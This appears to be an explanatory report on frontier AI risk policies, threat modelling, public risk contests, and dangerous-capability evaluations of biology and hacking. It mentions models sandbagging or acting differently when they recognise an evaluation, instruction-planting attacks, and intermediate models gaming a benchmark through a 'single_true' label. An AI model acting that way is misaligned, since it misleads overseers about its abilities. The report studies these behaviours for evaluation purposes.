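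Anthropic has moved further from its original design. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with external review. Anthropic still uses capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, with a higher threshold for novel weapons than for existing ones. In its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for existing weapons. Its risk report also has a section on misalignment in high-stakes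 settings, which the evaluation group METR reviewed in October.

The table compares the main entries on each list, leaving out OpenAI's Research Categories.

| Policy | Misuse | AI research and misalignment | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Three tiers, but none yet for harmful manipulation |
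| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation | Machine-learning research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Separate thresholds for existing and novel weapons |

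OpenAI appears twice because the list it keeps for legal reasons differs from its own. The legal list covers smaller disasters, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also includes manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own list a year earlier.

### Writing a threat model as a chain

To design a test for a category such as cybersecurity, the team writes a threat model that lists the steps to causing harm in order and notes what the person attempting them already has. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's threat models. For biological threats, OpenAI divides the process into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and tests models on the sensitive information each stage requires.

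A made-up example shows how such a chain directs the testing. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and a certain kind of person using ordinary tools has a 90% chance of completing the first, then 50%, 5%, 60% and 80% for the rest. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well. The chance of finishing the project is the product:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 1.1%

If a model makes the first step certain, the total rises only to 1.2%. But if it raises the third step from 5% to 25%, the total rises to 5.4%, five times the original figure. So the team should start by measuring how much the model helps with the third step. They would learn little about the danger from testing the first step, even though that test would be easier to write and might produce answers that look alarming.

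Testing the steps in the chain one at a time can also mislead. If the same model raises the chance of success at the second step from 50% to 75%, the total becomes 8.1%, although neither improvement would have looked that serious alone. The number of people who try matters as well. With 100 attempts at the original odds, about one would succeed on average. If the model also made the project look easy enough to attract 300 people, about 24 would succeed on average at 8.1%.

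No real team knows these probabilities very precisely, but writing them down is still useful. Two experts who disagree about the overall risk can find the step they disagree about, and someone can then design an experiment to test it. The bigger weakness is that real people don't have to follow the chain. They can retry a step, hire someone to do it, or find a way around it, possibly with the model's advice. A low score on the third step would then be falsely reassuring. A team can look for other routes, but it will find only those its members and advisers can think of, which is a good reason to ask other people.

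### The Preparedness Challenge of 2023

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a stream of work on "unknown unknowns", which included the Preparedness Challenge. According to McKay's *OpenAI Launches Preparedness Challenge to Accelerate Understanding of Frontier AI Risks*, entrants had to outline a unique and catastrophic way to misuse Whisper, Voice, GPT-4V and DALL·E 3, which together handled text, speech and images. The scenario had to be imaginative but also probable. It is hard to meet both requirements, since people have already thought of many of the most probable scenarios.

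OpenAI offered $25,000 in API credits to each of up to ten winners. These credits pay for using OpenAI's models in one's own software, so the prize was worth most to people who were already building with the models. It would have been less useful to, for example, a hospital pharmacist who had thought of a serious risk. Offering credits fits the contest's second aim, which was to find candidates for the Preparedness team.

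OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. It noted that the ten best included proofs of concept and explained what AI added over an approach without it. That comparison is the most useful thing to request in such a contest, because it makes entrants think about uplift. Many frightening scenarios involve a chatbot only incidentally, and a preparedness team can do little about those.

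OpenAI announced ten winners and listed nine, with a one-line description of each. Four were about disrupting essential services: causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country, interfering with aviation, hindering access to medical care, and tampering with a patient's medication. Three involved information, and covered exposing private details, reconstructing classified material, and selecting targets for blackmail and scams. The last two were extortion through cyberattacks and planting instructions that make a model give dangerous responses.

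The list is more varied than the framework's categories, which suggests that the contest found risks the team hadn't included. Several entries would be hard to justify under the 2025 criteria, though. Exposing private information can ruin lives, but it seems unlikely to kill thousands of people. Planting instructions is a way to attack a model, and it is unclear what catastrophe would follow.

### How the weights choose the winner

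OpenAI named its four criteria but gave no weights for them when it announced the winners. The weights can determine who wins, as two hypothetical entries show.

In the first entry, a person uses a model to write thousands of different objections to a town's plan for a new car park, so that officials can't find the real ones. The entrant has tested the idea with volunteers and explains it very well, but it isn't new and the harm is small. In the second entry, a person uses a model to write fake customer complaints that lead a manufacturer to recall a safe kettle nationwide. This idea is more original and the harm would cost more, but the entrant has no evidence that the complaints would deceive a manufacturer. A judge scores each entry from 1 to 5.

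| Criterion | Car park | Kettle | Equal weights | Weights favouring new and large risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical rigour | 5 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| Uniqueness | 2 | 4 | 25% | 30% |
| Scale of damage | 2 | 4 | 25% | 40% |
| Clarity | 5 | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| Car park's total | | | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Kettle's total | | | 3.25 | 3.5 |

The car park wins with equal weights, but the kettle wins easily with the other weights. If the organiser splits the weight equally within each pair of criteria, the kettle wins whenever uniqueness and damage together get more than about 56% of the total weight.

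Each set of weights suits a different goal. A company that wants to recruit researchers should care about rigour and clarity, since those are the skills it would be hiring. If it wants to find risks it has missed, it should care mostly about uniqueness and damage, because its own staff can do the rigorous work later. OpenAI wanted both recruits and missed risks from one contest, and two separate rankings would have avoided the conflict. It would also help to treat clarity as a minimum standard, because judges can ask an entrant to explain a confusing but original idea, and good writing doesn't make a harmless idea more important.

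### The 70% who worried about persuasion

Roughly 70% of the entrants emphasised that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive. They wrote about online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. None of the nine published winners is mainly about political persuasion, although the scam and blackmail entry comes close. This is probably because uniqueness was a judging criterion and so many entrants had raised persuasion.

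The 70% is a poor measure of which risks entrants thought mattered most. By McKay's account, the call for entries suggested persuasion as one of the threat categories. The products also produced speech and pictures, which have more obvious uses in propaganda than in fields such as biology. Still, the entrants agreed with OpenAI, which was tracking persuasion at the time and said it was studying the subject.

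The 2023 framework rated a model Medium for persuasion if it could match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A model was High if it could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium. The model's arguments were about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics, but it did not outperform the best human writers.

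OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, summarised this as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe, and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It said it would address the problem by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. It also argued that many of the solutions have to come from society at large.

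OpenAI's 2025 explanation has some merit, since a manipulated election kills nobody directly and its effects are usually slow enough for people to respond. But in 2023 OpenAI had described a model at the Critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and the explanation didn't address that possibility. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a category five months after OpenAI's explanation for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" when the stakes are high, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

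The rating of o1 also doesn't show how OpenAI would have rated a stronger model. A model that outperformed the best human writers would exceed Medium, but it is hard to say whether it would reach High, because the 2023 definition doesn't explain how to compare a chatbot with a country-wide change agent.

A threat model of persuasion also has to account for how many people a propagandist can reach, as well as how strong the model's arguments are. For example, if one conversation with a chatbot moves a person's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but a propagandist can get only one person in 50 to have one, average opinion across the population moves by 0.2 points.

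In this hypothetical case, the propagandist's main problem is getting people to talk to the chatbot and making the effect last. A test that measures only how convincing the model's arguments are would miss both.

More would therefore have to happen before a persuasive model caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is defensible on that ground. But moving persuasion to the Research Categories would have made more sense, because they exist for capabilities whose threat models need work. OpenAI now does something similar in its legal framework, where it lists harmful manipulation, describes its approach as exploratory, and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

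### What an open call can't tell the company

Even a good entry is only a hypothesis, which the team can write out as a chain of steps and test. It doesn't establish how likely that route to harm is. A proof of concept usually shows only that one step works, under conditions the entrant chose.

A public call also cannot show that the list of risks is complete. But organisers can roughly estimate how much is still missing, using a method I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next entry will raise a new theme is about equal to the number of themes that have come up exactly once, divided by the number of entries. If 400 entries contained 20 such themes, about one in 20 further entries would probably raise a new one. Organisers can work this out in an afternoon and use it to decide whether to extend the deadline.

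But the estimate applies only to more entries from the same sort of people, so it leaves out ideas they would never have. A contest that offers API credits and hints at a job will attract programmers. Criminals with practical experience have little reason to enter, and people who work with classified information may not be allowed to. Accepting entries in several languages helps a little. Inviting particular professions would probably help more, since someone who has worked in an air traffic control centre or a bank's payments department knows which failures the staff there fear.

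The choice of winners also depends on a small group of judges. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran a contest for essays that might change its views about AI. The judges did not endorse everything in the essays they chose. The summary *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* says that a different panel might have picked other winners, and that the winning topics aren't a guide to the organisation's priorities. The same cautions apply to the ten entries that OpenAI chose from hundreds.

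### What to publish

OpenAI promised at the start to publish novel ideas and entries. Publication helps other developers, who may face the same risks, and gives entrants some recognition. It also creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it shows attackers which ideas the judges selected. Publishing one-line descriptions was a reasonable compromise, though a line about interference with aviation is of very little use to either an attacker or an airport's security staff. For a dangerous entry, the company could send the full text privately to those who would have to defend against it.

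Keeping methods secret doesn't justify withholding results. OpenAI said the contest revealed kinds of risk that were new to it, and it expected this to improve its tests and protections. When it announced the winners, it didn't identify any entry that had led to a new threat model, a changed test, or a new safeguard, though several may have. Without a record of such changes, outsiders can't tell whether the contest improved the company's testing or only produced good publicity and a few job candidates.

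The record could be short, stating for each winning entry whether, a year later, the company had written a threat model, whether it had built a test, and whether any model had passed that test. Yes-or-no answers would reveal almost no sensitive information. A finding that AI gave no advantage would be just as informative as a finding that it did. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives little sign that the company plans to repeat the exercise. It lists internal research, academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government as sources of advice on which risks to track, but does not mention a public contest.

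### Later calls ask for more than an idea

Most later calls have asked for something closer to a finished test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran a competition for new benchmarks called SafeBench and announced the winners in its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The competition attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 in cash, the same amount that OpenAI had offered in credits. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could run it. An entrant who meets those standards has done much of the work that a company would have to do itself if it received only a scenario. Anthropic, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have also offered to pay outsiders for evaluations or test tasks.

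OpenAI's next large open call, in 2025, concerned gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it had publicly released. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Durner, an entrant, writes in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants had to find vulnerabilities and harmful behaviours that nobody had reported before. They could experiment on the model, so they had less need to speculate about what it might do. Durner reports that there were more than 600 submissions and that fifteen teams later presented their work.

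Asking for benchmarks or vulnerabilities instead of scenarios makes entries easier to check, but it narrows what people look for. A benchmark needs a danger that someone has already defined, and a vulnerability has to exist in a model that people can use today. Neither format is well suited to an economist who sees how a future model could cause a run on a country's banks. The two kinds of call work best in sequence, with developers first asking for scenarios and then offering to pay for tests of the best ones.

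Durner's own entry is a good example of how the later format can produce evidence about a known risk, even when it doesn't identify a missed one. The entry received an honourable mention, and the judges singled out its work on whether the model behaves differently when it appears to recognise an evaluation. OpenAI had already listed sandbagging as one of its Research Categories, for risks it could not yet measure well enough to track.

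## Measuring whether a model gives dangerous help

Once a team has written a threat model, it has to find out whether a particular AI model would help with the difficult steps. An automated benchmark is the cheapest way to do this. Having experts work with the model or watch what it does alone costs more, and a randomised trial comparing people with and without the model costs the most. Developers combine these methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated biology tests, expert red teaming and two uplift trials. Any of these methods can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

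### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that a computer can apply. A team can easily rerun one on every new version of a model, but building one takes a lot of work. For one virology test that OpenAI uses, PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed 322 questions about problems in laboratory experiments. Someone also has to find out what a good score is. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave the virology test to 36 experts, who averaged 22%.

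OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four benchmarks that measure whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work. For three of them, OpenAI set an indicative threshold at about the 80th percentile of experts' scores. For the fourth, a test of unwritten know-how, it used the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| What the questions cover | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
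|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

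High scores on tests like these show that the model has useful knowledge, but not that a novice could use it. An expert who writes a question about a failed experiment includes the details that matter and the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter or notice when the model's answer is wrong.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grading program for one cybersecurity benchmark couldn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added a second check. OpenAI also dropped a test of AI research skills, partly because some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which made low scores hard to interpret.

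Many of the most realistic benchmarks are also small. On a new OpenAI test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one. The difference is large, but Astra's 45% success rate is imprecise. If the 22 targets were a random sample of similar software, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 65%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned that the company's published intervals can be too narrow for small tests. These intervals reflect how much the model's results vary when it repeats the same problems, but not how much they would change with different problems.

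### Bringing out what a model can do

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how testers elicit its answers. The most obvious obstacle is refusal, because many questions on a test of dangerous knowledge look like requests that developers train models to turn down. Testers want to know what the model could do without its safeguards, and a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked.

Whether Astra passes the 80% threshold on the know-how test depends on how refusals are scored. Its scores on the 60 questions are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Counting refusals as failures gives 63%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own calculations, which would give 86%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious estimate, which gives 90%. Each question has four options, so if Astra had only been able to guess at the 16 it refused, it would have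 scored about 70% on average.

Developers can avoid this guesswork by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained not to refuse. OpenAI used a helpful-only Astra in its tests for the Critical biology threshold, where the public version would have refused too often. It also gave SecureBio access to a helpful-only Astra.

The extra training can change a model's abilities as well as its refusals. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the right policy when testers are looking for the most a model can do. The gap between the scores is a good reason to test both versions.

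Elicitation also includes giving the model suitable tools, good instructions, several attempts and enough computing time. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, criticises the budget for one biological design task. The human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), which cost $50 at public prices. The reviewers estimate that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. They suggest giving the model a larger budget and publishing how its score changes. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it reflects the limits of the budget as well as the model's ability.

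OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". Better prompts, further training, more time or different software around the model might bring out abilities that the testers didn't see. Completing a dangerous task under fair conditions shows that a model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the task is too hard for the model or that the testers didn't find the right approach. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model has reached a threshold than at showing that it hasn't.

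Models may also recognise that they are being tested or deliberately underperform. Developers can't reliably detect this, so a reassuring score is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model used that ability to get the answers. A benchmark is contaminated when the model can get the answers another way, usually because they were in its training data. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could also browse the web, so it could look up an answer it was supposed to work out. If it did, its score would overstate its reasoning ability.

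Sometimes a test contains clues to its own answers. In one OpenAI benchmark, the model had to pick which of five proteins designed to bind to a target actually did, without being told that the correct number was always one. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the models' transcripts, and it is retiring the benchmark. The final Astra scored 0%, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

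The best protection against contamination is to use answers that nobody has published. In three of OpenAI's new tests for the Critical biology threshold, the model must predict the results of real experiments that OpenAI's scientific collaborators had not yet released. Astra scored below the threshold on all three, but OpenAI admits that setting the thresholds was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

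A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A high score still shows that a model has at least the abilities needed to pass, but not how much more it can do. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because they were saturated. It is also considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table.

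A test can saturate even when it is protected from contamination. For Astra, OpenAI added a benchmark in which models analyse programs without seeing their source code. The programs were written privately for the test, so a model couldn't have memorised them. Given four attempts at each task, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69% and Astra solved 99%. The test was already almost useless for measuring further progress when it first appeared in an OpenAI system card. Developers have to keep replacing tests, and each replacement makes it harder to compare a new model with older ones.

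### Testing Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI ran into both problems when it assessed Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. It had to decide whether the model met the Critical threshold, which a model could meet by, for example, exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Exploiting a flaw means using it to make software do something it shouldn't.

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and the change that repaired it. It has five attempts at each flaw and gets credit for each additional level of control it gains over the program. Astra scored 100%, even when set to reason for the shortest time.

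A perfect score doesn't show how far Astra's ability extends. The score might also have come partly from memory, because people had discussed the flaws publicly before OpenAI trained the model. On one task, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different known flaw.

To test Astra on flaws it couldn't have memorised, OpenAI built a private version with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. Astra gained full control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits, so memory can't explain all of its success.

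This result still fell short of the Critical threshold. The benchmark started from flaws that others had already found, and it covered only one component, without all the protections that surround it in a finished browser. Finding a flaw in a complete product is a different task and usually takes much longer.

OpenAI's security experts therefore gave Astra two complete and widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to work out for itself how to break into them. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents.

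Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the version they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain privileges it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and did not name the products, some of which may still be vulnerable.

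The browser test shows what experts add to an assessment. An automated grader would probably have recorded the first exploit as a full success, because it could not detect that the target was easier than it should have been. But experts are expensive, and long tests like these can cover only a few targets. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" systems.

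An outside company, Irregular, partly addressed this by testing Astra on more targets, in 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of breaking into hardened products. The two companies may have used different standards for "hardened", or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and helpers, but the published descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell. Together, the results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-defended software, and weaker evidence that it can do so in many critical systems. OpenAI was still right to treat the model as Critical, because it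 had seen the central ability directly and it holds that tests reveal only part of what a model can do.

### Expert judgement in biology

A team can test a software exploit by running it, but nobody can responsibly carry out a dangerous biological task to test a model's help. Experts have to judge written plans or use a harmless substitute for the task. Their judgements cover things that a benchmark misses, such as whether a plan is practical and whether the model knows which problems are important.

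One of the automated tests SecureBio ran on Astra measures whether a model can get around the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous genetic material. Astra's helpful-only version produced the first response SecureBio had seen that got full marks on both criteria. But experts who read the response found possible problems with efficiency and reliability, and couldn't say whether it would work in practice.

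Experts are scarce, and they can disagree. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that Anthropic's expert evidence on Mythos 5.1 may have come from fewer than ten people, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. With a panel that small, replacing one strict grader with a lenient one could change the average noticeably. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but thought this much evidence would be too little for more powerful ones. They also worried that human assessments would be too slow to keep up with new models.

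Expert assessments often lack a comparison group as well. If a team produces an impressive plan with a model's help, someone has to estimate what the same team would have done without it. Participants can give their opinions, but people aren't very good at judging how much a tool has helped them.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

A randomised trial measures how much a model helps people, rather than relying on opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so any large difference between the two groups' results probably comes from the model. Until recently, most published biology trials of this kind used written tasks. OpenAI's January 2024 study, for example, had 100 participants but didn't test whether they could do laboratory work.

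Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested how much LLMs help novices in biology in the summer of 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results.

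Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for reaching the goals. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

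The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, that would mean a rate anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

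The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and calculated that they needed 75 people in each group. The tasks were much harder than they had expected. With the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

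The trial's other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, keeping cells alive and growing outside the body, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

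Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, it suggests that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, at least for people like these participants.

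The researchers also learned why good benchmark scores hadn't led to more success in the laboratory. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often made mistakes in a task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing materials. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

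Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models came to think the models helped them less, while those who didn't have them became more convinced that AI would have helped. This is a good reason to be careful with tests that rely on people's own estimates of what they could have done without a model.

### Why the result says little about later models

This trial's main result does not rule out that the models tested substantially help novices in the laboratory, and it is out of date for later models. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks.

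Some of the obstacles the participants faced could also change. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised systems make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory procedures, and that people are getting better at using AI. They advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it didn't measure how much AI would help with those steps or how much they would still hold a novice back.

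Newer models score higher on some relevant benchmarks. Astra achieved the best score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, and its helpful-only version reproduced published biological AI models more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol's helpful-only version did. But Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another of SecureBio's biology tests. Nobody can predict from these scores how many novices would finish the laboratory tasks, because the 2025 trial showed that benchmark scores are only loosely connected to novices' success in the laboratory.

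Repeating the trial for every new model isn't practical. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, more than 22,000 hours in total, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. By then, developers had released newer models. Trials are more useful for calibrating quicker tests. If researchers found which short tasks or benchmark questions best predict success in the laboratory, a team could use those on new models and run a full trial only occasionally.

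### Two decisions without proof

Developers have to make decisions before a trial like this could finish. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, while Hong's participants were still at work. As a precaution, it treated the product as High in biology and switched on the safeguards for that level, although it wrote that it didn't have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

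Sixteen months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of the company's two biology thresholds. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's confidence in this judgment had been falling. In June it had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and it held its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

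The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came largely from people using it on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it exaggerated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

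These results support Anthropic's decision, since a team still needs an expert to pick out the workable ideas. The participants' claims about what they could have done alone are weaker evidence, for the reason seen in Hong's trial. The graders' estimate is probably more reliable, though it is still an opinion about work that nobody tried to reproduce.

Anthropic and OpenAI treated uncertainty differently, but their mistakes would also have had different consequences. If OpenAI had wrongly classified ChatGPT agent as below High, it would have released the agent without the safeguards for that level. Anthropic already had biology safeguards in place because its models had reached the lower threshold. The public version of the model, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong protections against misuse in biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A wrong decision by Anthropic would not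 leave the model unprotected, but it would still matter because protections designed to stop novices may not be enough against a skilled team.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold but doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a sudden jump before it happened. Each new model does slightly better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement isn't enough to cross the threshold. At some point, someone may find a way around the weaknesses that make the current models' plans impractical. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its decision.

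The doubt is reasonable because danger doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to test scores. If only poor judgement prevents a model from replacing an expert, a modest improvement in judgement could greatly increase what a team can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

It would help to write down in advance which results would change the decision. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between Anthropic's two thresholds, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. For example, Anthropic could commit to more testing as soon as any plan scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility. A company would then have to respond to partial progress rather than wait for proof that a model had crossed the final threshold.

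Warning levels work only if the company tests often enough to notice when a model reaches them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. This was the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. An earlier internal version was much weaker, so a team that had tested only the earlier version would have badly underestimated the model.

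## Deciding on safeguards, pauses and release

Once a company finds that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to choose safeguards and judge whether they are good enough before it can decide whether to release the model, delay its release, or pause development.

### From a test result to a decision

At OpenAI, staff compile a model's test results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study. The group also considers how sound the test was, so a high benchmark score alone doesn't establish that a model has crossed a threshold. If a model looks likely to cross one, staff start work on safeguards without waiting for the group's decision.

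Staff next write a Safeguards Report. They list the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm in a particular product, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. For a model that is good at hacking, the list might include a criminal with a new account, a criminal who has taken over a security researcher's account, and a user who divides an attack into harmless-looking requests. Testing how often the model refuses unvetted users gives useful evidence about the new account but much weaker evidence about the stolen one, because the company may allow security researchers to make requests it blocks for others.

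OpenAI used to judge safeguards by rerunning its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model may score low on such a test simply because it refuses direct questions.

After reading the Safeguards Report, the advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes changes such as giving fewer people access. Leadership then decides. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. A figure might be falsely precise, since nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Without one, though, a lot depends on the results OpenAI requires of each safeguard. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing those requirements, so outsiders may see a model's score but not know what score would have delayed its release.

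OpenAI publishes its preparedness findings with each frontier model. For major releases, it promises to explain why it released the model. For models above High, it also describes the safeguards, omitting details that would help an attacker. Outsiders can use this record to check whether the company keeps its commitments. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly a new California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said it was confident that it complied with the law.

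### Why Critical models need safeguards during development

A model with High capability in biology is dangerous mainly when people outside the company can use it. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misuse before release, and during development it concentrates on protecting the model from theft. For cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misalignment before employees use a High-capability model on a large scale.

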